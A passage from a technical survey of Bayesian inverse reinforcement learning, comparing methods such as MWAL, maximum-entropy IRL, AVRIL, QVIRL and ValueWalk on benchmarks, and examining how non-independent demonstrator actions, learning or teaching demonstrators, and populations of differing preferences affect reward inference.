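2. Find the optimal policy for the current weights.
3. Compare the amount of each feature that this policy collects with the demonstrator's amount.
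4. Shrink the weights, most of all for features on which the policy did well, and return to step 2.

Finally, the apprentice picks one of the policies from step 2 at random and follows it. With enough rounds and data, its value is at least the demonstrator's plus v*, minus a small error. The game value v* is never negative and can be positive. Suppose MWAL is given only the assumption that coins and gems are both good. If a demonstrator collects three coins and two gems, and some route yields four coins and three gems, that route is better whatever the weights, so MWAL's policy beats the demonstrator's.

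### The 2011 test

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis compared their two samplers with the linear program, PolicyWalk and MWAL on random MDPs and mazes. In the random MDPs, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the states, with some overlap. In the mazes, a move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random adjacent square. They averaged the results over 100 random environments and gave every method the same demonstration. Each method's score was the value its policy lost compared with the optimal policy, summed over all states.

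The demonstrators followed the softmax rule with β between 1 and about 20. The Metropolis-Hastings sampler, run for 10,000 steps, beat the demonstrator in every setting, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. The Gibbs version sometimes beat the demonstrator but was less consistent. MWAL's performance stayed close to the demonstrator's but never exceeded it. On average, the linear program and PolicyWalk did not improve on the demonstrator, and in many runs they did significantly worse.

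The difference remained as demonstrations in the random MDPs grew from 10 steps to 5,000, with the two samplers improving much more than the other methods. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis conclude that the others did not fail simply because they estimated the demonstrator's policy poorly. The ranking also stayed the same as the number of states rose to 200.

A softmax demonstrator is fairly easy to outperform. The demonstrator in this test knows the optimal Q-values and loses value only because it sometimes picks a worse action. An apprentice that ranks the actions correctly and always takes the one it rates highest avoids this loss. In the three-square gridworld, a demonstrator with β = 1 loses up to 2.6, while an apprentice that goes right everywhere loses nothing. An imitator that took the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state would gain in the same way, but the 2011 test didn't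 include one.

MWAL had no such opportunity to outperform the demonstrator, because Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis gave it features that record how much time the agent spends in each state. The discounted time over all states adds up to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so an apprentice that spends more time in one state must spend less in another. The imaginary opponent can then put all the weight on a state where the apprentice spends less time than the demonstrator. The game value is therefore zero, and the best the apprentice can do is visit every state exactly as often as the demonstrator, even when those visits result from the demonstrator's mistakes. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis suggest that MWAL is too conservative because it plans for the worst case, but with these features it could guarantee only that the apprentice would match the demonstrator's performance.

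The other two baselines were also at a disadvantage. The linear program assumes that the policy it receives is optimal, but a softmax policy is not optimal. PolicyWalk started from the linear program's solution and used the likelihood without its denominators, so its poor result largely repeats the linear program's. The samplers, by contrast, had the correct model of the demonstrator and a prior from the same family as the distribution that generated the rewards.

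Reviewers of the paper also questioned the loss, which counts every state equally. An apprentice may rarely visit some states, so different weights could change the ranking. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis reply that they checked and found the Metropolis-Hastings policies "strictly dominating", which would make the weights irrelevant. They don't show that check.

### Whole routes, and a test with real drivers

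The softmax likelihood treats behaviour as a series of separate choices. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assign a probability to each whole path ζ. If $f_\zeta$ lists the features along the path and θ their weights, then

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}}$$

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning chooses the distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy among those whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's. The algorithm raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator encountered more often than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of any feature encountered less often. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at an inferior local optimum. The algorithm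 returns a single set of weights.

The two models' probabilities differ even for equally good routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, and the other two share a road before they split. Under the softmax rule, the two roads out of A have the same optimal Q-value, so the separate route gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues regard the softmax result as a fault, because the number of junctions along a route affects its probability and the best policy may not be the most probable one.

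Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whom they recorded driving more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the models described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of each road type and the number of left turns. The researchers fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points.

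| Model | Distance shared with the true route | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Softmax over actions, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Softmax over actions, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy over routes | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning looks for road costs that give the drivers' routes a lower total cost than the alternatives by a wide margin. The maximum-entropy model did best, and the differences were statistically significant. It beat the better softmax version by about 2.2 percentage points, or 165 trips. Based on the difference in log probability, it also made the drivers' routes about 2.9 times as probable per trip. This may overstate its advantage, because Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model within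 a limited set of reasonably good routes and don't say whether the softmax model had the same restriction.

Each model had one set of fitted weights, and neither used a sampler. The test therefore compares two accounts of how people choose and does not measure the value of a posterior.

### Copying actions and learning Q-values directly

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. It can work well. Osa and colleagues report that ALVINN, a network with five hidden units that mapped camera images to steering commands, drove across North America. But the model learns only from states the demonstrator visited, so after a mistake it may reach a state unlike any in its training data and have no basis for recovering.

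*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) works with Q-values and derives the reward from them, as ValueWalk does. However, it uses *soft* Q-values, where the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated Q-values instead of their maximum. A junction with two equally good exits is therefore worth ln 2 more than a junction with only one of them. In the three-route example, this raises the probability of the shared road from a half to two-thirds, as in the maximum-entropy model. For a fixed policy, each table of soft Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward. IQ-Learn returns a single Q-function, so it gives no measure of uncertainty.

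### Variational approximations to the posterior

A variational method picks a family of simple distributions, often normal ones, and adjusts their parameters to bring them as close as possible to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar introduced one for this problem in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their method, AVRIL, trains two networks together. One gives a mean and variance for the reward of each state-action pair, and the other gives a single estimate of its Q-value. For each recorded step from (s, a) to (s′, a′), training maximises

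$$\log \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,p\big) \;+\; \lambda \log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big)$$

The first term is the softmax log likelihood. The second penalises the relative entropy (KL) between the reward distribution q and the prior p. As *$\mathcal{X}$-KD* (2026) observes, this likelihood doesn't depend on the reward, so a third term has to link the two networks. This third term is high when q assigns high density to the reward that the Q-values imply.

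This tie controls AVRIL's apparent uncertainty about the reward. Suppose the prior is normal with standard deviation σ and the Q-values imply a reward at the prior mean. Setting the derivative of the last two terms to zero gives q a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-\lambda}$. At λ = 0, q is the prior, and at λ = 1 it collapses to a point. The user chooses λ, and the number of demonstrations doesn't enter the formula.

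Bajgar and colleagues observed this sensitivity in a nine-square gridworld, using a version of AVRIL that knows the transition probabilities and applies the third term to every action in every state. With λ = 0.1, the posterior essentially reverted to the prior. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five squares, where it should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, the posterior collapsed almost completely in eight squares. These results roughly match the formula, by which the collapse should begin at λ = 1/5 if the prior term appears once per state, as in their 2024 version, and the third term appears once for each of five actions.

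Their own variational method, QVIRL, keeps a distribution over the Q-values instead of a single estimate. Each training step works as follows:

1. A network gives every state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space. Pairs with nearby positions have strongly correlated Q-values.
2. The program approximates the value of each next state, which is a maximum of several normal variables, by another normal variable.
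3. The Bellman equation then yields a normal distribution over rewards, and the program computes its relative entropy from the prior.
4. The program computes the probability of each recorded action, averaged over the uncertainty in the Q-values.
5. It adjusts the network to make the recorded actions more probable and the relative entropy smaller.

Step 2 uses a method that Charles Clark published in 1961. If two actions have independent standard normal Q-values, the larger Q-value has a mean of 0.56. A cruder option uses the distribution of whichever action has the highest mean. In this example it would give a mean of 0 and so overestimate the reward of the preceding action by 0.56γ. Bajgar and colleagues found that the cruder version also works well in most cases.

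For two actions, the formula in step 4 is

$$P(a) \approx \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\dfrac{\beta\,\Delta}{\sqrt{1 + 3\beta^2\sigma_\Delta^2/\pi^2}}\right)}$$

where Δ is the mean gap between the two Q-values and $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of that gap. With β = 2 and a gap known to be 1, a coffee lover at the fork visits the café 88% of the time. If the gap has a standard deviation of 1, this falls to 79%. The correlations from step 1 matter because both Q-values can be very uncertain while their difference is not.

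In continuous tasks, QVIRL can compare its rewards with the prior only at a sample of points. Bayes' rule no longer determines the balance between prior and data, so the user has to set it.

### ValueWalk on three control tasks

Bajgar and colleagues (2024) compared ValueWalk with AVRIL, behavioural cloning and energy-based distribution matching, another method that imitates from recorded data alone. They used the pole, pendulum and spacecraft tasks and gave each method 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 demonstrated trajectories. They repeated ValueWalk's runs with five different sets of demonstrations and tested each apprentice on 300 new episodes.

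With 15 trajectories, ValueWalk and AVRIL both came close to the demonstrator's performance, though ValueWalk needed fewer to do so. As expected of a Bayesian method, ValueWalk's predictions for 100 held-out trajectories became more accurate and more confident as the number of training trajectories grew, while AVRIL's tended to become less confident. When trained on few landings, AVRIL gave the demonstrator's actions an average log probability of about −10, equivalent to a probability of 0.00005 for each action, compared with 0.25 for guessing at random among the four actions.

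Bajgar and colleagues took the baseline scores from the AVRIL paper instead of running those methods themselves, but they used the same pool of demonstrations. They also tried AVRIL with networks as small as ValueWalk's, which usually made AVRIL perform worse.

The test doesn't show much about the inferred rewards, because no apprentice used them to plan. ValueWalk's apprentice instead chose the action with the highest median Q-value across the samples. Used this way, ValueWalk resembles behavioral cloning that averages over many plausible networks, with the reward prior giving less weight to networks that imply unlikely rewards. Such averaging often helps when data are scarce, which fits the finding that ValueWalk's advantage shrinks as demonstrations accumulate.

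### A hundred gridworlds with a reference posterior

In a 2026 comparison, Bajgar and colleagues measured the accuracy of the posterior itself. They generated 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares, each with five demonstrations of up to five steps by a softmax demonstrator with β = 2. In each world, they drew 5,000 samples with ValueWalk, treated these as the true posterior, and checked how closely the posteriors from QVIRL and AVRIL matched it. They gave AVRIL the transition probabilities and set its λ to the value that worked best on ten separate gridworlds.

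| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Return, planning with the mean reward | 75 | 71 | −22 |
| Return of a cautious policy in the worst 10% of the posterior | 62 | 50 | 14 |

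Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy for the true reward scores 100. AVRIL's intervals miss nearly half of the true rewards, so it is badly overconfident. QVIRL's intervals are about right, and its policies are nearly as good as ValueWalk's.

The prior alone would also cover 90% of the true rewards, so good coverage doesn't show that a method learned from the demonstrations. If the prior's standard deviation is 3 and the log density is averaged over squares, the prior alone would score about −2.52, compared with −2.43 for ValueWalk, so the demonstrations added little. They contain at most 25 actions for 64 squares, which leaves most of the posterior close to the prior. QVIRL matches ValueWalk on these measures, but this is an easy test. The returns are a harder test because they depend on the few rewards the demonstrations give information about.

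AVRIL normally chooses actions using its Q-network, but its return of −22 comes from planning with its mean reward. The Q-network does less badly. The distance between its predicted action probabilities and ValueWalk's was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for QVIRL. The low return therefore shows that AVRIL's rewards are unreliable for planning, but it gives little reason to reject AVRIL's policies.

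The learners were given the true β and, as their prior, the distribution the rewards were drawn from. After drawing the rewards, however, the generator made the tenth of the squares with the highest rewards terminal, so an agent can collect those rewards only once. The learners were also given the locations of the terminal squares, but their prior doesn't account for what these imply about the rewards, so it overestimates the rewards of squares where an agent can stay. This may be why ValueWalk's policy averages 112 across its own posterior but only 75 under the true rewards.

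The same study tested whether each posterior could guide requests for up to 30 more trajectories from the demonstrator, chosen by expected information gain. QVIRL improved nearly as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests. AVRIL has no distribution over Q-values, so Bajgar and colleagues had to sample rewards from its posterior and plan for each one.

### Tasks too large for ValueWalk

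QVIRL also runs on larger problems. In the spacecraft task and in a simulated motorway with other cars, it matched the demonstrator with fewer trajectories than AVRIL, IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods caught up once they had 15 trajectories in the spacecraft task and three on the motorway.

The Atari tests used 20 demonstrations per game, with screen images as the only input. The table gives average game scores with their standard errors.

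| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | 597 ± 48 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 740 ± 31 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | 658 ± 34 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | 701 ± 42 |

The differences between QVIRL and IQ-Learn are within the margin of error, so QVIRL provides a posterior without a clear loss of performance. Cloning does almost as well in Pong, which suggests that the game is too easy a test to separate good methods.

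QVIRL predicted held-out actions clearly better than IQ-Learn, with log likelihoods of −2.1 against −12.4 in Pong and −5.2 against −9.0 in Space Invaders. If these are averages per action, a uniform guess among the six actions in either game would score −1.8 and beat every method. Often in these games the action hardly matters, so a softmax demonstrator chooses almost at random and confident predictions score badly. QVIRL gains from averaging over its uncertainty, which makes its predictions less extreme. Making the other methods' predictions less confident might close part of the gap.

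ValueWalk has no results on Atari. Bayesian REX used MCMC there, but it learned from rankings and used fixed features, whereas QVIRL trains its whole network on the demonstrator's actions.

### What sampling buys

In the gridworlds, ValueWalk's average return is about four points higher than QVIRL's, but each average has a standard error of about two points, so the true difference could be smaller. ValueWalk's 12-point lead in the worst cases is clearer. QVIRL's normal distributions match the centre of the posterior better than its tails, and a cautious policy depends on the tails. But ValueWalk's own samples define those worst cases, so its cautious policy optimises the same measure used to evaluate it. ValueWalk also takes hours where AVRIL takes minutes, and it is limited to problems no larger than the spacecraft task.

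Samplers can also be used to check faster methods. AVRIL's policies perform respectably in several tasks, and comparing game scores alone would not reveal that its intervals contain only half of the true rewards. ValueWalk's samples also show where a normal approximation fits poorly, for instance where a reward's distribution is skewed. These checks need only a few small problems, so it matters less that sampling is slow.

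Most of this evidence comes from demonstrators that researchers built to fit the model. In the 2011 and 2026 experiments, the demonstrators followed the softmax rule exactly, and in 2026 the Bayesian methods were also given β. Those tests show how well each method computes the answer when its assumptions are true. PolicyWalk still beat the linear program in 2007, when the demonstrators did not follow the softmax rule, but they were programs designed to optimize a reward that the model could express. The taxi drivers are the only people in these comparisons, and the maximum-entropy model predicted their routes better than the softmax over actions that PolicyWalk, ValueWalk and QVIRL all assume. Sampling the softmax model's posterior more accurately would not correct that error.

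## Are a demonstrator's actions independent of one another?

PolicyWalk, ValueWalk and QVIRL all score a record by multiplying one probability for each action. Some such product always exists, because an observer can take the actions one at a time and make each probability conditional on everything before it:

$$p(D \mid R) \propto \prod_t p(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, R)$$

The history $h_t$ consists of all the states and actions recorded before step $t$. Ramachandran and Amir justify leaving $h_t$ out of the softmax likelihood by assuming that the demonstrator's policy is stationary.

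That assumption justifies multiplying the action probabilities together if each is conditional on the policy. Given the policy and the current state, each action is drawn independently of the others. The probabilities can be conditional on the reward instead only if the reward completely determines the policy, which under the softmax rule also requires a known β. Ramachandran and Amir concede in a footnote that the probabilities should be conditional on β too, but treat it as a fixed parameter for simplicity.

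Suppose the better of two actions has a Q-value 1 higher than the other, and β is equally likely to be 0.2 or 5. A demonstrator picks the better action 55% of the time if β is 0.2 and 99% of the time if β is 5, so the first choice is the better one with probability 0.77. Observing that the first choice was the better one makes the high β more likely, which raises the probability that the next choice is also the better one to 0.84. The choices are therefore dependent given the reward alone, as they were under the gamma prior that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put on β. This dependence is mild, but other causes create much stronger dependence.

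### Counting one decision ten times

Suppose the walker at the fork decides once where to spend the next ten mornings, then goes to the café each morning without reconsidering. With β = 2 and the same Q-values as before, this single decision adds 2 to the log-odds of "coffee", which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. The product likelihood instead adds 2 for each of the ten visits, which gives log-odds of 20, or odds of about 485 million to one.

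A book lover would have made the same decision 12% of the time. An observer who watched many such walkers go to the café would therefore be practically certain about each of them but wrong about one in eight, and no convergence check would detect these errors.

Lowering β to 0.2 would bring the log-odds back to 2, but the model would then treat one decision by a careful person as ten decisions by a careless one. It would also predict a trip to the library on 45% of future mornings.

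### Demonstrators who are still learning

A person who is working out a new task changes policy from one attempt to the next. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, handle this by simulating the learner. For each candidate reward, their program does the following:

1. Start a simulated learner whose Q-value estimates are all zero.
2. Compute the probability of the next recorded trajectory under the learner's current softmax policy, and multiply the candidate's likelihood by it.
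3. Work out what rewards that trajectory would have earned if the candidate were true.
4. Update the learner's estimates with those rewards and return to step 2.

Changes in a learner's behaviour are evidence of its preferences. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, action A normally yields an apple and action B a banana, but the outcome is switched with probability ε. At ε = 0.5 the choice of action doesn't affect the chance of getting either fruit, so a demonstrator who knew this would choose at random and reveal nothing about its preferences. Now suppose a learner tries A, gets an apple and mistakenly takes that one result as its estimate of A's value. If the fruit it likes is worth 1, the other is worth −1 and β is 2, an apple lover repeats A with probability 0.88 and a banana lover with probability 0.12, so the learner's next choice is evidence of which fruit it likes.

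A learner's demonstrations can distinguish rewards that a fixed policy's cannot. Giles and Chan built a four-state problem with four candidate rewards that all lead to the same softmax policy, so a demonstrator who had already settled on that policy provided no information about which reward was true. But 500 trajectories from a learner with β = 5 were enough to identify it. In a five-by-five gridworld, the learner was sometimes more informative than the fixed demonstrator at β = 2, but less informative at β = 10.

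These gains depend on knowing that the demonstrator is learning. The gridworld had 25 candidate rewards, so each started with a probability of 4%. After 181 trajectories from a learner, an observer who assumed a fixed policy assigned the true reward a probability barely above 4%. An observer who made the opposite mistake, treating a fixed demonstrator as a learner, did about as badly.

The observer usually needed only a rough knowledge of the learning rule. Giles and Chan varied a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the rest of a trajectory the learner uses when it updates an estimate. When the true value was 0.5, the observer assigned the true reward a probability of at least 20% for every assumed value from 0 to 0.8. However, all the demonstrators were simulated, and the observer always knew β. When the observer wrongly assumed a fixed policy, the earliest trajectories were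 the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

With enough data, the damage can fade even if the observer ignores the learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a learner that follows the softmax rule for its current estimates, where the total error in those estimates grows more slowly than time. In the simplest case there is only one state. The observer finds the share $p_t(a)$ of past choices that went to each action, ignores their order and inverts the softmax:

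$$\hat R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_b \log p_t(b)\Big)$$

This is also the reward that maximises the product likelihood, which treats the learner as if it had never changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound its distance from the true reward, apart from a constant added to every action, and the bound shrinks slowly towards zero. With two actions whose rewards differ by 1, β = 2 and a total learning error of √t, the bound after 10,000 choices is still about 0.5 at 95% confidence. Most of that comes from random variation in the choices and only a little from the learning.

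The paper lists as an open problem whether an observer of such a learner can guarantee good actions. A weaker guarantee already follows from the paper's bound, because an observer who acts on an estimated reward loses at most twice the estimate's largest error. It is still an open question whether there is a guarantee that doesn't get worse when some actions are rare.

An observer can recover the whole reward only if the learner keeps trying worse actions at rates that carry information about their rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider an observer who knows only that the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average shortfall from the best action goes to zero. This observer can find the best action but not the rest of the reward. For example, a learner that always plays action 1 has no regret whether only action 1 gives a reward or every action gives the same reward, so the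 observer cannot tell these two cases apart.

### Demonstrators who are teaching

Someone who wants to be understood chooses actions for their effect on the observer. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, model a teacher who works out what a naive observer would conclude from each possible trajectory τ, using the ordinary softmax likelihood, and favours the trajectories that lead to the right conclusion:

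$$P_{\text{show}}(\tau \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid \tau)^{\omega}}{\sum_{\tau'} P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid \tau')^{\omega}}$$

The exponent ω sets how strongly the teacher prefers informative trajectories. Because the formula assigns a probability to each whole trajectory, the teacher's next action depends on what the earlier actions have made clear.

In the first of two experiments, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. Those rewarded for a partner's performance took a route that helped rule out the other goals in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others.

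The other experiment had 58 participants and three colours of tile, and each colour was either harmless or took away 2 points. People who were showing lingered on harmless coloured tiles and made an average of 1.38 revisits to squares they had already crossed, against 0.10 for people who were just doing the task. The softmax planning model was the better fit for those who were doing the task, and the teaching model for those who were showing. The teaching model still fitted showing better when the planning model was allowed to behave more randomly, so random variation alone doesn't explain the difference between showing and doing.

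Ho and colleagues then gave the trajectories to a standard maximum-likelihood method, which treats the actions as ordinary softmax choices. It recovered the tile rewards better from showing than from doing, even though its model of the demonstrator was wrong. This makes sense because, in their teaching model, the teacher chooses actions to inform a naive learner of this kind.

However, the method succeeded partly because Ho and colleagues allowed only the goal tile to have a positive reward. Without that restriction, it might have assigned a positive reward to a harmless tile because the demonstrator visited it repeatedly. The method also returns a single estimate, so the test couldn't show whether a posterior based on the same trajectories would have been too confident.

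### Behaviour planned in stages

The walker with a ten-day plan made a choice at one level and carried it out at another. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, build these two levels into the likelihood for a robot that learns from one to three demonstrations. In place of a reward function, they infer an intent E, a short program that turns a scene into goals and constraints, such as putting the utensils in a pot in order of size. The demonstrator chooses a plan z, for example which objects to move and in what order, and then a trajectory τ that carries it out. The observer sees only the trajectory, so the likelihood adds up the plans that could have produced it:

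$$p(\tau \mid E) = \sum_z p(\tau \mid z, E)\, p(z \mid E)$$

Both factors are Boltzmann distributions, each with its own β. A plan is more probable if there are many high-reward ways to carry it out, so a plan that works with only one grasp has a low probability.

If two intents lead to the same movements once the plan is fixed, the movement factor cancels and only the choice of plan counts as evidence. For the walker, this correctly gives log-odds of 2 for the whole ten days. The model now assumes independence only between separate demonstrations, given the intent, so the movements within a demonstration can depend on one another.

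A program can't list every plan or integrate over every movement. Zandonati and colleagues therefore score a small set of plans from a planner and use a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) to propose the candidate intents. On 25 simulated tasks about arranging objects, their method succeeded in 59% of new scenes after three demonstrations, compared with 22% for a vision-language model without the planner's scores. On a real robot arm, their method beat such baselines by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and by 28 after three.

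This shows that scoring intents with a planner helps. Zandonati and colleagues don't compare the two-stage likelihood with one that multiplies over individual actions, so we can't tell whether the two-stage form contributes to the improvement.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Actions can also look dependent because the state omits information that the demonstrator acts on. Suppose a demonstrator fetches coffee and takes it to an office, and earns a reward only on delivery. In the corridor it turns left towards the machine when its hands are empty and right towards the office when it has a cup. An observer who records only positions sees it turn left half the time, which under the softmax likelihood implies that it is indifferent between the two turns. Once the state includes whether the demonstrator has coffee, each turn is predictable from the state, and knowing earlier actions doesn't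 improve the prediction.

The observer may not know in advance what the state should include. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer this along with the reward. Their candidates are reward machines, which have a few internal states and output rewards when labelled events, such as picking up a cup, change those states. For each candidate, the program replays the demonstrations to find the machine's internal state at every step, combines that with the demonstrator's position and solves the resulting MDP. Two candidates can therefore assign the same recorded action to different states. For each candidate, the likelihood of the demonstrations is still the usual product of softmax factors.

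It is unclear what the average of two reward machines would mean, so Topper and colleagues used simulated annealing to search for the single best one. They tested this on three gridworlds, giving the program the number of internal states and the possible reward values.

| Task | Demonstrator's average reward | Apprentice's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge without getting wet | 1.0 | 1.0 |
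| Deliver coffee | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver weak or strong coffee | 1.37 | 2.0 |

As in the 2011 test, the apprentice outperformed the demonstrator in the coffee tasks by avoiding the demonstrator's random mistakes. Topper and colleagues didn't run a method without memory for comparison, but they cite earlier experiments in which such methods often earned no reward.

The scores can't be used to judge uncertainty, because the method divides the log likelihood by a temperature to keep the search moving. This temperature never falls below 50, and in the recharging task it never falls below 200, so the 25,000 recorded actions in that task have the weight of at most 125.

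### Mistakes that repeat

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If the observer knows the reward and β, a Boltzmann model gives route B the same high probability on the fifth morning as on the first. Treating β as unknown helps only a little, because with two routes even β = 0 gives the longer one a probability of one half. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces β with a function of the state, so that a person can be careless at one junction and careful at another. The probability of choosing the longer route at each junction still cannot exceed one half unless the function can be negative.

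Laidlaw and Dragan instead put the Boltzmann distribution on whole policies:

$$p(\pi \mid R) \propto \mu(\pi)\, e^{\beta J_R(\pi)}$$

$J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of the policy π, and μ is a base distribution that sets how consistent people tend to be before the reward is considered. The observer has to infer π from the demonstrator's actions, so each action helps predict later ones.

Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments use a μ that gives more weight to policies that nearly always do the same thing in a given state. Suppose a person has only two routes, and always taking the longer one lowers βJ by 2. With this μ, the model gives the longer route a probability of 20% on the first morning, 71% after the person has taken it once and 93% after they have taken it four times.

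The same model limits double counting. Suppose always going to the wrong place lowers βJ by 2 for coffee lovers and book lovers alike. The walker's first visit to the café then multiplies the odds of "coffee" by 3.9, but further visits can never raise the total factor above e², or about 7.4. This is because repeated visits establish that the walker has a habit, and the habit is a single piece of evidence about the reward.

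Laidlaw and Dragan tested the distribution over policies on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, with a known reward. In all three kitchen layouts, a Boltzmann model predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing. Although this version of the Boltzmann model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, it still makes each action independent of earlier ones given the current state. The distribution over policies predicted nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other players, using no human data except the current game, which lasted under three minutes.

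Computing this distribution is hard because it covers every possible policy. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that turns random numbers into policies. They leave reward inference to future work, so their results don't show how much better the inferred rewards would be.

### When the simple model is good enough

A model can predict actions badly and still lead an observer to the right goal, so Laidlaw and Dragan go too far when they argue that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, inferring the correct reward from behaviour will be impossible. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), the Boltzmann assumption leads to the right optimal policies in the limit of unlimited data only if the real demonstrator takes optimal actions most often. Someone with a few bad habits who usually picks the best action in each state can meet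 this condition. The commuter on route A doesn't, and an observer inferring the reward would conclude that the commuter likes route A.

Sometimes the dependence only repeats the evidence. If every decision fills ten entries in the record, the log likelihood of every candidate reward is ten times what it should be. Under a flat prior, the most probable reward stays the same, but the posterior is too narrow by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. An apprentice that plans with the estimated reward may lose little, but one that uses the spread of the samples to bound its loss, or to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations, will set the bound too low or stop too early.

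Decisions that take different lengths of time also distort the estimate itself. If every step carries similar weight, a choice that takes fifty steps counts for more than ten one-step choices. A modeller who knows where each decision begins can keep only one action from each.

The order of the actions can reveal some of these problems. A learner's choices drift over time, and a reward that depends on past actions makes the demonstrator alternate regularly between actions in the same state. A settled habit shows neither pattern, so ten habitual visits to the café look the same as ten independent choices by someone who strongly prefers coffee. To tell them apart, the observer has to watch the walker somewhere the habit doesn't help, or watch other people who have the same goal.

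## Several demonstrators or several goals

Watching more people helps only if they want the same thing. Suppose half of the walkers at the fork love coffee and half love books, and β is 2 for all of them. Each walker goes to their favourite place 88% of the time, but as a group they visit the café and the library equally often. An observer who pools the records under one reward will conclude that the two places are equally good, and grow surer of this as more walkers pass. The pooled reward predicts a 50% chance of the café for every walker, although each walker's actual chance is either 88% or 12%. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead study demonstrators who share a goal but differ in skill.

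### What the rewards have in common

The observer could instead infer a separate reward for each walker, but one person's record may be too short to reveal much. A compromise is to assume that the rewards come from a common distribution and to infer that distribution too. The rewards are independent given the distribution, but because the observer doesn't know it, each person's behaviour is also evidence about what the others want.

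Suppose nine walkers have passed the fork so often that we have no doubt they love coffee. A tenth walker arrives and goes to the library once.

| Assumption | Probability that the tenth walker prefers coffee |
|---|---|
| All ten share one reward | over 99% |
| The rewards are unrelated | 12% |
| The rewards come from a population with an unknown share of coffee lovers | 58% |

The last figure starts from a uniform prior on the share of coffee lovers. After nine coffee lovers, the expected share is 10/11, so the odds that the tenth walker is also one are 10 to 1 before the walker chooses. The library visit then divides those odds by 7.4.

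### Learning a population of rewards

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf built a hierarchical model of this kind in the 2011 paper that also introduced the policy-optimality prior. A task in their model can be a different job, or the same job done by someone with different preferences. The model generates M demonstrations as follows:

1. Draw the parameters of a reward distribution, and of a gamma distribution for β, from a prior over such parameters.
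2. For each task m, draw a reward function $R_m$ and a coefficient $\beta_m$ from those two distributions.
3. Generate demonstration $D_m$ with the softmax rule.

Their simplest sampler runs steps 1 and 2 many times and gives run k the weight

$$q^{(k)} \propto \prod_{m=1}^{M} p\big(D_m \mid R_m^{(k)}, \beta_m^{(k)}\big)$$

A run therefore counts only if it produces a good reward for every task. If one draw in ten suits any given task, one run in 10²⁰ suits all twenty. Averaging the likelihood over several draws for each task before multiplying across tasks would avoid wasting many of these runs, because the tasks are independent once step 1 has fixed the parameters. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also describe a Metropolis-Hastings version, which produced their main multitask result.

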